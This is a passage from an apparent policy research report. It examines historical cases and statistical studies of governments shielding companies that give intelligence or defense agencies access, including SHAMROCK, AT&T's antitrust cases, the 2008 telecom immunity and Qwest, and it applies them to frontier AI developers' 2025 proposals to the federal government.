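A few people in Congress knew about the arrangements. In June 1948 Forrestal's office asked for an amendment that would let agencies chosen by the President obtain foreign governments' messages. Officials told the chairmen of the Senate and House Judiciary Committees about the government's position with the telegraph companies. The Senate committee approved the amendment in a closed session, though not unanimously, and let its chairman decide whether to send it to the floor. Forrestal's representative told the chairman that the department did not want "an airing of the whole matter" so late in the session. The amendment did not pass, but the companies kept supplying telegrams. One Defense official thought the effort had still been worthwhile because it gave the administration enough justification to continue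 the arrangements.

SHAMROCK gives a mixed result on the four tests. The order was reversed, since the companies gave access for two years before Forrestal made his promise. The promise clearly departed from normal treatment, because the executive branch is supposed to enforce the law, not promise in advance to ignore violations. Concealment from legislators was nearly complete.

The companies made their help depend on protection, at least at the start. The only evidence on whether the protection also depended on their help comes from Western Union International. In 1968 one of its vice presidents found an NSA microfilm machine in the company's transmission room. The courier who collected the film said he worked for the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement. In 1972 company officials discovered that the copying was continuing and stopped it. The committee's account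 mentions no penalty. By then, though, the promises were more than twenty years old and the company was supplying traffic to only one country, so the NSA may not have cared enough to retaliate.

A repeated game between two calculating parties poorly describes the program's long middle period. None of the companies could find a written agreement. The executives who ran the program in later years assumed that someone had checked its legality long ago, and none of the witnesses recalled any assurances. Turnover kept the secret exchange going, rather than weakening it as one might expect, because the newcomers did not know there was anything to question. The companies also did not notice when the government changed the terms. They had understood that the government would extract only foreign traffic. After RCA and ITT moved to magnetic tape in the 1960s, the NSA could search the telegrams for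 Americans on its watch lists, and it did so without telling the companies.

Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK on May 15, 1975. The NSA said the program had lost its value and the risk of exposure had grown. By then Senate investigators were close to uncovering it, largely by chance. *Time of Investigations Part 1*, an internal Department of Defense history, recounts that the committee had meant to study only the CIA until its staff found references to SHAMROCK during a document search. The NSA would not confirm the program in June, and in July it offered to tell only Church and his vice chairman, John Tower. After newspapers printed parts of the story, the NSA gave a detailed briefing in September. Church read the findings into the public record on November 6, over the objections of Tower and Barry Goldwater, who thought publication would harm national security.

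The government did not prosecute the companies. Instead, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created a court to approve wiretaps for intelligence purposes. The act protected a carrier from lawsuits for helping the government if it had a court order or a written certification that no court order was required by law. After 1978, a telephone company asked for secret, informal help could no longer claim that the rules were unclear.

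### AT&T, Sandia and the 1956 decree

AT&T's experience comes closer to what a frontier developer might want, because the company's legal trouble was unrelated to the help it gave the government. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone service, and Western Electric, its equipment-making subsidiary. The department wanted to separate the two and split Western Electric into three. Four months later, Truman asked AT&T to take over the Sandia Laboratory in New Mexico, which assembled atomic bombs and engineered their parts.

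*Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman 1988) reconstructs the negotiations between AT&T and the Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw the weapons laboratories, from both sides' letters and memos. AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, brought up the antitrust suit at his first meeting with the commission. He asked how AT&T could accept the job when the Justice Department was trying to break up the combination of companies that qualified it. The commission's lawyers consulted the Justice Department, which saw no antitrust reason to hold back the contract. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, then spoke to Truman and reported back to Wilson.

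Wilson's own memo of that report comes close to a written record of a tacit exchange. Lilienthal conveyed "in an indirect way" that the Justice Department had no program to press the suit. Wilson also got the impression that the company could carry on without further attack, though he noted that these things were "only inferentially indicated." He accepted the Sandia job on July 1, 1949, and insisted on taking neither profit nor fee.

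The Justice Department refused AT&T's request to postpone the case, so Wilson had not secured formal protection, if that was what he expected. The case still stalled until 1951, and Furman doesn't establish why. Furman argues that the company also had other motives, including a long history of defense work. Sandia published this study while an AT&T subsidiary was running the laboratory, which is a reason to discount the study's kinder judgments a little, although it does include Wilson's memo.

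AT&T got substantial relief under the next president, Dwight Eisenhower. His antitrust chief, Stanley Barnes, inherited 144 active cases and wanted to resolve as many as he could. History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* describes private meetings in 1953 at which Justice officials suggested they would let AT&T keep Western Electric if the company gave them something to save face. Defense officials lobbied Barnes to dismiss the case. AT&T, which was building missiles and running Sandia, had persuaded the Pentagon that losing Western Electric would hurt this work. Attorney General Herbert Brownell also met AT&T's general counsel informally at a resort in West Virginia. According to Time's *A Most Peculiar Slap at Ma Bell*, Brownell offered what the company's lawyer called a "friendly tip" on how to negotiate a settlement.

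The two sides settled on January 24, 1956, through a consent decree, an agreement that a judge signs and can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric, and in return it promised to license its patents and stay out of every business except regulated communications. That ruled out computers, but AT&T's managers did not consider this concession very significant at the time, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*.

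The government's evidence had not been tested in court. In *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, a later ruling on what the decree meant, Biunno (1981) noted that the court had heard no testimony and decided no issue of fact or law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate telephone service, advised the Justice Department that it did not think separation was necessary. Bernard Strassburg, an FCC staff lawyer, had drafted a paragraph admitting that the commission did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would make them, but that paragraph was not in the version the commissioners sent.

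The timing is poor evidence of a bargain. Almost seven years passed between Sandia and the decree, and the change of president during that time offers a simpler explanation. Eisenhower's officials were generally friendlier to business and were clearing a backlog.

There is no record of AT&T threatening to leave Sandia if the case went on, so the usual sign that help was conditional is also missing. AT&T hardly needed to make a threat, because Wilson had argued that the laboratory's work depended on the close connection between Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, the company's research arm. If he was right, the government would lose part of AT&T's help by winning its lawsuit, whatever AT&T wanted. A developer whose model had become part of military planning could make the same argument in good faith.

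The strongest evidence is that the attorney general departed from normal practice by coaching AT&T's lawyer at a resort. Congress learned of it only in 1958, when a House antitrust subcommittee held hearings. The subcommittee condemned the settlement in its *Report of the Antitrust Subcommittee* (1959). *Company Replies*, a news report on the government's next suit against AT&T, counted the affair among the few major scandals of the Eisenhower administration, but added that no one ever faced charges. The decree stood, since a subcommittee cannot reopen a court judgment.

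### The breakup that the Pentagon opposed

The hearings damaged the reputation of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, and many of its lawyers spent the 1960s waiting for another chance to sue AT&T. In November 1974 the department sued again, this time seeking to separate the company from its local telephone companies as well as Western Electric. The trial began in January 1981, days before Ronald Reagan became president.

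The Pentagon intervened again in 1981. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983) prints much of the correspondence. On February 21, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote to the Attorney General that control of the country's strategic weapons relied heavily on AT&T's network. He then told a Senate committee that he wanted the antitrust case against AT&T dismissed. In April his deputy, Frank Carlucci, made the same demand of William Baxter, the new head of the Antitrust Division. Baxter told reporters that he would take the Pentagon's concerns seriously but did not intend "to fold up my tent and go away."

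Defense officials then wrote a longer paper, with help from AT&T and other companies. It predicted that a breakup would do serious harm at once and have a "lethal long-term effect" on network planning. AT&T's lawyers surprised the court by producing a copy as evidence, which angered Judge Harold Greene. In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981), he considered, among other issues, whether AT&T had written or co-written the paper and whether anyone had behaved improperly in preparing it or passing it to the company. He eventually admitted it on the ground that it expressed views the department had long held.

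A task force of several cabinet departments recommended that Reagan order the case dropped, but the decision remained with Baxter. In September Greene refused to dismiss the case, writing that the government's evidence showed several violations of antitrust law. AT&T's executives concluded that they would probably lose. They settled in January 1982 and gave up the 22 local companies, which became independent at the start of 1984.

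The Pentagon had made much the same argument in the 1950s and got most of what it wanted. In 1981, however, the government's evidence was already coming out in open court, and reporters were questioning Baxter about Weinberger's position within seven weeks of the first letter. Baxter also pressed on because he thought AT&T could use the steady profits of its regulated local service to undercut competitors in other markets. The Tunney Act, passed in 1974, now also required a judge to decide whether an antitrust settlement served the public interest, and Greene spent months considering public comments before approving the AT&T settlement with changes.

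The Pentagon's defeat was only partial. AT&T kept Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, the parts it valued most, and won the right to sell computers. The settlement also required the local companies to set up a single point of contact for national security emergencies. Most newspapers reported the deal as a victory for AT&T.

The Pentagon's 1981 intervention on AT&T's behalf had almost none of the features of a patronage bargain. It happened largely in public, and one of its main statements was testimony to senators. The Pentagon also needed no favor from AT&T to take its side. Dependence alone can lead a security agency to advocate for a company, and the Pentagon relied on AT&T to plan, run and repair the network that carried its orders. Bolling, an Army communications officer, treats the loss of that single manager as a real danger.

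### Wiretapping after 2001 and the immunity of 2008

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some communications of people in the United States without court orders. The agency again needed the carriers' help, and it gave them assurances much like Forrestal's, this time in writing. According to an October 2007 report by the Senate Intelligence Committee, the companies received letters at regular intervals, each stating that the President had authorized the activity. All but one also stated that the Attorney General had determined it to be lawful. The exception, which covered less than sixty days, attributed that determination to the President's counsel.

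As in 1948, a few legislators knew about the program. From October 2001, the White House briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees, and sometimes the leaders of both chambers. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he could not properly evaluate the program because the secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. He could do little more than keep a copy of the letter.

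The *New York Times* revealed the program on December 16, 2005. Customers and civil liberties groups then filed about forty lawsuits against telephone companies. In the best-known one, against AT&T, a retired technician named Mark Klein supplied documents about a secure room in San Francisco where, he said, equipment copied internet traffic for the NSA. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it would expose state secrets, but Judge Vaughn Walker declined in July 2006.

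Congress then protected the companies through the FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed on July 10, 2008. The act required courts to dismiss such suits if the Attorney General certified certain facts. For the program in question, he had to certify that the company had helped with an activity that the President authorized between September 11, 2001, and January 17, 2007, to detect or prevent a terrorist attack, and that the company had received a written request stating that the activity was authorized and lawful. The judge could review only whether substantial evidence supported the certification, so the companies could avoid liability even if the surveillance had been illegal.

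Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith on official assurances in a national emergency, and that they could not defend themselves in court because of state secrecy. The Senate committee added that companies facing years of litigation might refuse to help in the future. Opponents replied that AT&T and the other companies had large legal departments and knew the 1978 law well. They also thought the lawsuits were the public's best chance of learning what had happened. The Senate voted 66 to 32 against removing the immunity. Walker dismissed the suits against the companies in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the law in 2011.

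The opponents had the stronger argument about information, since the dismissals ended any prospect of making the carriers produce their records. The supporters' argument about fairness is harder to reject. If the government tells a company in a letter that its conduct is lawful, the company should be able to rely on that to some degree, and the officials who wrote the letters were more to blame than those who obeyed them.

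The timing test provides little evidence of a bargain here, because the letters came with the requests and the immunity came years later. The evidence of conditionality is also weak, since the immunity covered past conduct and no president could withdraw it from a company that stopped cooperating. But legislators openly made a conditional argument about future help, saying that the companies might stop giving access if they weren't protected. The immunity was also a large departure from normal treatment, because Congress rarely wipes out pending lawsuits this way.

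Most of Congress did not know about the access while it was happening, but Congress granted the protection publicly, by recorded vote. After the access was exposed in 2005, the carriers endured two and a half years of lawsuits and bad publicity and came out with stronger protection than any defense secretary could have promised them. This outcome differs from the simple model of a secret exchange, in which exposure ends the arrangement or punishes the parties.

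### Qwest

Joseph Nacchio, chief executive of Qwest from 1997 to 2002, claims that the NSA retaliated against his company for refusing a request. In court papers unsealed in October 2007, he described a meeting at NSA headquarters on February 27, 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks. He had gone to discuss Groundbreaker, a contract worth billions of dollars to modernize and run much of the agency's computer and telephone equipment. NSA officials also asked Qwest for something else, which is censored in the papers. Nacchio said that he refused because he thought it was illegal, and that the agency then denied Qwest the Groundbreaker work and other business.

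Nacchio's lawyer had already said in May 2006 that the government asked Qwest for its customers' calling records in the fall of 2001. He said Nacchio asked whether there was a warrant, learned that there was none, and refused the request.

If the February account is true, this is the only one of these episodes in which a company refused an agency's request and the agency punished it for refusing. Some evidence supports the account. James Payne, who had run Qwest's government business, told federal investigators that the NSA kept returning to the request after the meeting. He also recalled a feeling at Qwest that frustrating the NSA could hurt the company with other agencies. Qwest did not get the Groundbreaker contract, which the NSA gave to a group led by Computer Sciences Corporation in July 2001.

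Nacchio had a strong motive to make his claim, which weakens it. Prosecutors had charged him with insider trading for selling Qwest shares in 2001 while he knew that the company was likely to miss its financial targets. He wanted to tell the jury that he had been optimistic because he expected lucrative secret contracts. The judge kept the classified evidence out, and in April 2007 the jury convicted him on 19 counts. The trial did not settle whether his claim was true, because the jury could decide what he knew when he sold his shares without finding out why the NSA chose another supplier.

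There were innocent reasons for that choice. Qwest was in financial trouble and later had to correct its accounts by more than two billion dollars. The Groundbreaker contract was also for running computer systems, which was not Qwest's main business.

Settling the question would require the NSA's evaluations of its bidders from before and after February 27, and testimony from the officials who made the choice. It would also help to know how the agency treated carriers that agreed. The government has never published any of this. The claim meets the timing test if one accepts Nacchio's dates, but conditionality and normal treatment remain unproven. It is unknown whether anyone told Congress about the refusal at the time. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk is a modern counterpart, except that the government imposed that penalty openly and a court could review it.

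### What happened after exposure

| Episode | Time hidden | What ended the secrecy | What became of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | About 30 years | Senate investigation and press reports | Promises went unrenewed after 1949; no company faced charges |
| Settlement of the 1949 AT&T suit | About 5 years from the first private talks | House hearings | The decree lasted until 1982 |
| Pentagon's 1981 defense of AT&T | Under 7 weeks | Senate testimony and a press conference | Did not prevent the breakup |
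| Wiretapping after 2001 | About 4 years | Newspaper report | Congress wrote it into law |
| Qwest's refusal (alleged) | Over 5 years | Nacchio and his lawyers | None; the claim is of a penalty |

Exposure alone did not end a company's protection in any of the five episodes. AT&T lost part of what it was defending only in 1982, when the Pentagon's intervention became public before the case settled and a judge and a prosecutor were both free to ignore it. The 1958 House hearings came two years after the decree, too late to change it. Five episodes are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that legislators gain much more from learning about a favor while it is pending than from investigating it thoroughly afterward.

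The alarms that worked were less dependable than the theory of fire-alarm oversight assumes. They depended on a technician who had kept some documents, a chief executive who was trying to stay out of prison, and Senate staff who were looking for something else.

The main weakness of the historical evidence is that historians can study only the bargains that somebody exposed. Suppose, for illustration, that every secret bargain has a 3 percent chance of exposure each year. Half of them would still be hidden after 23 years. An investigator who looked ten years after they began would find only about a quarter of them, all exposed within a decade. The known cases therefore understate how long such bargains stay secret.

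These cases are probably unrepresentative in other ways. Large arrangements are more likely to become public because they have more witnesses, and a program that affects millions of customers gives people a right to sue. A developer's private briefing to a few NSA officials would have few witnesses and give no one a right to sue. Bargains that end in a quarrel also become public more easily than those that satisfy both sides.

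The bias can also make companies look guiltier than they are. Nobody holds hearings on a firm that helped an agency without asking for or receiving anything, so that kind of cooperation is also missing from the record. The cases show that officials have traded protection for access and that companies have asked for protection, but not how often either happened.

The Church Committee had a public mandate and access to the NSA's officials, but it still missed documents on SHAMROCK until its final report was nearly published. The NSA had assured the committee in 1975 that it had examined every document on the program. In March 1976, just before the report went to press, the Defense Department disclosed that a lower-level NSA employee had been holding a file on SHAMROCK. Nine more documents turned up in the National Archives in April, while the report was at the printer. Those nine revealed the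 amendment of 1948 and the two chairmen who knew, although Church had told the public five months earlier that no such legislation was ever introduced.

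## Statistical studies: do contractors and connected firms get lighter treatment?

Economists have compared hundreds of companies, some with close ties to the government and some without, to find out how often officials protect companies they rely on. They can count only visible ties, such as contracts, campaign contributions and directors with political careers, so their work provides evidence on whether officials go easy on companies that matter to them, but only indirect evidence on secret briefings.

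### Fraud by large and small defense contractors

*Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) is the closest test of whether the government's dependence on a company leads to lighter punishment. It studied companies accused of defrauding the Pentagon. The sample included 98 companies, 249 cases of alleged fraud between 1983 and 1995, and 396 press reports about them, according to *Fraud in the DoD* (McLaughlin and Rowe, 2019).

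Karpoff and his coauthors measured how each company's share price moved when news of the accusation broke. A fall reflects everything investors expect the accusation to cost the company, including fines, legal bills and lost contracts. The smaller contractors' shares fell, while those of the hundred largest hardly moved. If penalties were light for every contractor, or severe for every contractor, the two groups' shares should have reacted similarly. The difference fits what the study calls the influential contractor hypothesis, which holds that the government punishes companies it can do without and spares the ones it needs.

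Part of that gap may reflect company size, since the same fine would lower a large company's share price by a smaller percentage. A $50 million fine is 5 percent of the value of a $1 billion company but only 0.25 percent of a $20 billion one. The sample also includes only accusations that reached the press, and a large contractor probably makes the news for lesser offenses than a small one does.

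Suspension is easier to compare across companies, because it bars a firm of any size from new federal contracts, usually for a year or less. POGO's *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002), a watchdog group's review of 43 of the government's largest contractors, found that agencies had suspended only one of them since 1990, for five days. McLaughlin and Rowe, who were Air Force fraud investigators, describe two cases from the 1980s. General Dynamics received new contracts worth $892.2 million on the day its suspension ended. After Boeing mishandled Pentagon planning documents, the government debarred its Washington office, which supplied no goods or services.

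Fines have not hurt the largest contractors much either. By McLaughlin and Rowe's count, the top ten paid $7.4 billion in penalties over 24 years, less than 5 percent of the value of their contracts in 2018 alone.

Small companies can have a much harder time. McAdams, Elling and colleagues (2026), government contracts lawyers, report that in January 2026 the Small Business Administration suspended more than 1,000 firms from a contracting program, about a quarter of its members, for missing a deadline to submit financial documents. The comparison is loose because a firm suspended from that program can still compete for other federal work.

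Sparing a large contractor from suspension is usually legal. *Subpart 9.4* of the federal purchasing rules leaves suspension to an agency's discretion and allows it only to protect the government, not to punish. An agency that needs a company's submarines can conclude in good faith that suspending the company would not protect the government.

Replacing an accused supplier also has drawbacks. Brogaard and Coviello, in *Antitrust Enforcement*, studied Justice Department antitrust cases involving government procurement. Small and minority-owned contractors gained business while the accused companies were shut out, but procurement in those markets got worse, mainly on complex projects. A shortage of alternatives may therefore be enough to explain the light treatment of large contractors.

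The government also looks less lenient in better data. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting*, avoided the press problem by taking 296 whistleblower lawsuits from 2000 to 2012 directly from court filings. They tracked what the allegedly defrauded agency bought from each company in the four years around the filing. Agencies did not reduce the total value of their contracts with accused companies, but they replaced about 14 percent of their cost-plus contracts, which reimburse a company's costs and add a profit, with fixed-price ones, which leave less room to inflate the bill. When an investigation ended in a settlement, the government cut the company's contracts by about 15 percent.

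The government eventually declines to pursue most whistleblower accusations, so waiting for the investigation was not necessarily a favor. A 15 percent cut is a real penalty, but it is an average and could combine a large cut for ordinary suppliers with almost none for irreplaceable ones.

### Winning contracts and improving them later

Political connections are harder to study than fraud. A company that sells a lot to the government has more reason to hire former officials, so a simple comparison would show connected companies winning more contracts even if the connections were useless. The more convincing studies use an outside event that changed a company's connections but nothing else about it.

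The election of November 1994 was such an event, because the Republicans took both chambers of Congress from the Democrats. Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013), in *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts*, sorted publicly traded American companies by their directors' party ties. After the election, federal contracts rose sharply for companies tied to the Republicans and fell sharply for those tied to the Democrats. The result held after adjusting for differences between industries. The main weakness is that a new majority may also change what the government buys, and companies with Republican directors may have been better placed to sell it.

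Brogaard, Denes and colleagues (2021), in *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts*, used the sudden deaths and resignations of local politicians to study the effect of political connections. They found that connected companies bid low to win a contract and afterwards renegotiated the price, deadlines and incentives. Anyone who checked only the bidding would see the government choosing a cheap offer. The resignations are a weaker test than the deaths, which are close to random, because a politician may resign over a scandal that also involves the company.

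Of these studies, this one also comes closest to testing conditionality, because it compares how companies do with a connection and after they lose it. However, the connection ends because of something on the politician's side, not because the company stopped giving access.

Two studies of defense contracts estimate the size of the advantage. *The Lion's Share* (Ağca and Igan 2023) examines a period when the Pentagon suddenly had more money to spend. Companies that lobbied got contracts about one third larger than those of companies that did not. Most of the increase went to companies with limited ability to help the Pentagon efficiently, and it appeared mostly where contracts received less scrutiny. This pattern is hard to explain only by better companies lobbying more and winning more, although Ağca and Igan think merit explains part of the result.

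In *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, an international study, Cumming, Javakhadze and Suleymanov found that having former military personnel from the buying country in management raised the value of defense contracts by around 40 percent. A retired general may win business through friends or through knowing what armies need, and the data do not easily separate the two. The same doubt would apply to an AI developer that hired from the NSA.

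### Merger reviews, in days and dollars

Antitrust offers a cleaner test. The law requires regulators to review every merger above a certain size, so researchers can see the mergers that regulators cleared as well as the ones they challenged. *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2017) covers 1,013 mergers between publicly listed American companies from 1998 to 2010.

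| Result of the review | Mergers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved early, before the waiting period ran out | 479 | 47.3% |
| Approved later, without conditions | 480 | 47.4% |
| Approved with conditions | 48 | 4.7% |
| Regulators went to court to block it | 6 | 0.6% |

The study measured each company's political strength by the seniority of its legislators on the House and Senate Judiciary Committees, which oversee the antitrust regulators. Foot Locker, for example, scored 17 in 2007 because its senator had served nine years on the Senate committee and its representative eight on the House committee.

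Buyers with stronger representation had easier reviews, and the effect was concentrated in the 547 mergers most likely to harm competition. In those mergers, an increase of one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) in the buyer's score raised the chance of early approval by 12.1 percent and shortened the review by 4.2 percent. The 12.1 percent figure appears as a decrease in one passage of the draft, but the regression results fit an increase.

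Suppose 47 of 100 such mergers would normally win early approval, as in the whole sample. If the 12.1 percent is a proportional increase, better-connected buyers would win it in about 53. The average review took 139 days, so 4.2 percent is 5.8 days. The average deal was worth about $2.5 billion. If tying up that money costs 5 percent a year, those 5.8 days are worth about $2 million, less than 0.1 percent of the price.

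That is a modest favor, because regulators cleared almost 95 percent of the mergers unconditionally, so in most cases connections could only speed up approval. However, the sample may understate the influence of connections because it leaves out deals that companies dropped before the review ended, some of them probably after regulators privately warned of trouble.

Mehta and his coauthors did more than most to rule out other explanations. Seniority on powerful committees with no authority over antitrust made no difference, so the result does not simply reflect companies from influential states. When the target company was well represented on the committees that oversee antitrust, reviews went faster for takeovers it welcomed and slower for those it resisted. Good lawyers might explain either result, but it is harder to see why they would do better when their client's senator sat on the Judiciary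 Committee.

### Securities enforcement

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, has more freedom than the merger reviewers because it chooses which companies to pursue. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that companies with long-standing ties through contributions and lobbying were less likely to face enforcement, and paid lower penalties if they did face it. According to the International Business Times, Correia studied companies that corrected their published accounts between 1996 and 2006, since a correction often prompts the SEC to act. An extra $1 million in contributions over five years halved the chance of prosecution.

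A corporate political action committee can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, so $1 million equals 200 maximum contributions. Few companies increase their giving by that much, and an ordinary increase would have a far smaller effect.

Correia found less enforcement against companies that spend more on politics, but this might be because honest companies also give more. Steel's *Lobbying Against Enforcement* found a bias that probably runs the other way. In nearly two decades of data, companies that came under SEC investigation raised their lobbying spending by about 32 percent. That response should make companies that spend more appear to face more enforcement. Since Correia found less, the true protection could be even larger than her estimate. Steel's result also shows that many companies believe political spending helps them, though not that they are right.

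### Legislators as patrons

Much of the influence in these studies works through Congress. Bill Clinton was president before and after the 1994 election, so the contracts that Goldman and his coauthors tracked shifted without a change of party in the White House. The merger study is about members of two congressional committees. Correia found that contributions protected firms most when they went to politicians well placed to pressure the SEC.

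Those politicians use the ordinary tools of oversight. Mehta and colleagues quote Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, who said committee members "kept the heat on me" with telephone calls, letters, hearings and threats to the agency's funding. A committee can use these tools to demand favors from an agency as well as to question it about suspicious ones.

This complicates the idea that telling Congress would break up a patronage bargain. If a developer's home-state senator chairs the committee that hears about the briefing, the senator might well defend the arrangement. The motive could be constituents' interests or ideology rather than money. Srinivasan (2019), summarizing the later version of the merger study, lists both alongside special interests as reasons members get involved.

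Disclosure to Congress would therefore work better if it reached members of both parties and more than one committee. A single friendly chairman would be a poor safeguard, since SHAMROCK continued for 27 years after two committee chairmen learned of it. A developer may also need the executive's protection less than in the simple model, because it can openly use campaign money to seek protection from members of Congress instead.

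### Contracts that bring more scrutiny

Government contractors do not always get lighter treatment. *Government Contracting and Wage Compliance* found that American companies withheld less of the pay they owed workers after winning federal contracts, and that the decrease was larger where the government had more scope to monitor its suppliers.

*Unraveling the Impact of Distributed Government Authority* (Abdurakhmonov, Yu and Shi, 2026) examines whether Pentagon contracts change how often a separate regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), inspects a company. Companies with fixed-price contracts got less of this discretionary oversight, and those with cost-plus contracts got more. Abdurakhmonov, Yu and Shi think the Pentagon's careful vetting before it signs a fixed-price contract reassures OSHA, while open-ended reimbursement under cost-plus contracts makes OSHA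 suspicious.

If they are right, a military contract can lead another agency to relax its oversight without anyone in the Pentagon asking for it. An AI regulator might similarly assume that the NSA had already checked a model it was using. The developer would then get lighter oversight without any bargain. But the NSA would have tested the model for its own purposes, and might not have tested for the risk that most worried the regulator.

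### Favors that leave no data

All these studies depend on records, but some of the most valuable favors involve preventing a record from being made. In 1990 Northrop, a large aircraft maker, pleaded guilty in a procurement fraud case in California. In return, the prosecutor agreed to drop certain other criminal investigations of the company, and both sides agreed to say nothing publicly about that decision. Part of the plea agreement was sealed. The GAO, Congress's audit office, looked into the matter because whoever in Congress requested the review had asked how often this happened.

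GAO's *Defense Procurement Fraud* counted 38 criminal convictions among 28 of the top 100 defense contractors or their subsidiaries from October 1981 through June 1992. A researcher using a list like that could code Northrop's guilty plea as a punishment, but could not code the investigations that the prosecutor dropped as leniency, because a list of convictions omits them.

Suppose prosecutors open 20 cases against favored companies and 20 against others. They quietly drop ten of the cases against favored companies and impose the same fine in each of the remaining 30. Anyone who studied only the announced cases would find identical fines and conclude that no company got favorable treatment, although the favored companies were half as likely to be fined.

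Secret ties cause a similar error. A company that briefs an agency privately, but does not lobby or give to campaigns, would be counted as unconnected. Any favor it received would raise the average treatment of the unconnected group and shrink the measured benefit of connections. Journals prefer striking results, so studies that find no favoritism are harder to publish. This makes the benefit look larger, and nobody knows which error is bigger.

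### From many contractors to a few AI developers

The influential contractor hypothesis is about how hard a company is to replace, and frontier AI developers are generally easier to replace than the old defense giants. Lockheed Martin received $40.6 billion in Pentagon contracts in 2018, and no other company could have taken over its fighter jets. AI developers hold their leads for much less time, so this evidence suggests that a developer should expect leniency mainly while it is ahead, or once an agency has built its model into systems that are expensive to change.

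The studies of connections apply less well to secret briefings, because they measure votes, money and personal ties rather than information. The merger study's results held without computer services, one of the two largest industries in its sample, so technology companies do not seem to be a special case. But the sample left out privately held companies. The method also could not distinguish between the two best-known developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, because both have their headquarters in San Francisco and share the same senators.

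The small number of developers is a more basic obstacle. Suppose that two of four developers secretly brief the NSA, and only those two escape some punishment. This would be weak evidence of a bargain, because officials who spared two developers at random would pick the same two one time in six. Researchers usually want the chance of a coincidence to be no more than one in twenty, which would take at least six developers, with three giving briefings and only those three escaping punishment. An average across firms also can't show whether a particular firm received favorable treatment in a disputed case, such as the Justice Department's 2025 settlement with Hewlett Packard Enterprise over its purchase of Juniper Networks.

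A study needs only one company if it compares how the government treated a developer before and after the two fell out. The company's size, location and lawyers stay roughly the same, but whatever caused the quarrel may be reason enough for officials to treat the company differently.

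## The developers' own proposals: access in return for relief from state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI openly proposed exchanging access for protection. The White House science office had asked for advice on a national AI Action Plan and received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed the company's submission on March 13. He proposed that the government receive "learnings and access, where appropriate, in exchange for providing the private sector relief" from 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year.

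### OpenAI's terms

Lehane did not define "learnings and access," but he said officials would use them to stay informed about risks and about new capabilities useful to national security, to test models on the secure premises of federal agencies, and to compare American models with foreign ones. The Commerce Department would run the program, perhaps by remaking the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Participation would be voluntary for companies.

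Besides relief from state laws, companies that joined would get "glide paths" (presumably quicker and easier routes) to federal contracts, including national security work. The government would also share classified intelligence about threats with them and strongly protect any information they handed over. Elsewhere in the submission, Lehane asked for faster security clearances for developers that support national security and an end to caps on how much computing power friendly countries could buy, but he did not mention antitrust.

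The developer's written proposal made relief conditional. In it, Lehane asked the government to give "participating companies" protection from liability, including preemption of state rules. This implies that a developer that did not give the government access to its models would still have to obey those rules. Lehane also said in an interview published by Insurance Journal (2025) that companies that voluntarily worked with the institute to review their models could receive preemption in return.

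It is less clear how much relief OpenAI wanted. One passage refers to all 781 bills, on subjects as different as deepfakes and biased algorithms. Another refers only to state rules on the security of frontier models and cites as an example California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. OpenAI may have been offering access in return for freedom from most state regulation of its industry, or only for protection from a few laws that might never pass.

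Lehane described the exchange as part of a "tradition" but gave no examples. One possible example is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits over the threat data they share with the government. Forrestal's promise to the telegraph companies also covered the legal risk that their help created. OpenAI wanted relief from rules about the safety of its own products. Those rules would have applied whether or not it helped the government, so its proposal was closer to a patronage bargain than either precedent was.

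Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress," but he did not offer Congress anything in return for passing one, including a share of the learnings.

He also did not say from whom the government should protect the companies' information. Keeping it from competitors would be routine, but a broad rule could keep it from legislators too. OpenAI published its terms, but they did not provide for telling Congress what the agencies learned.

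### What Google and Anthropic asked for

Two of OpenAI's rivals answered the same request. The table compares OpenAI's submission with Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) and Anthropic's submission (2025).

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Relief for companies that take part | Preemption of laws that affect frontier models | No request |
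| Federal testing | Voluntary | Voluntary | Build the capacity now; require tests if evidence shows critical risks |
| Company information | Strong protection for what companies share | No forced disclosure of trade secrets | Encourage companies to share more |
| Stated reward for testing | State-law relief and easier contracting | Entry to foreign markets without repeat tests | None |

Google wanted both preemption and federal testing, but it did not offer one in exchange for the other. It proposed a different reward for testing, which it called "test once, run everywhere." A developer that had worked with its own government on narrow security tests could show the results to other countries, which would then let it enter their markets without testing the model again.

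Anthropic offered much the same access as OpenAI without asking for relief from state laws. It wanted the AI Safety Institute to survive, and it proposed classified channels between developers and the intelligence agencies. It also made requests that would serve its own interests: 50 gigawatts of new electricity for the AI industry, more federal purchases of AI, and tighter limits on the chips that Chinese competitors could buy. But its submission is evidence that a developer may want to brief security agencies even if it gets no relief from state laws.

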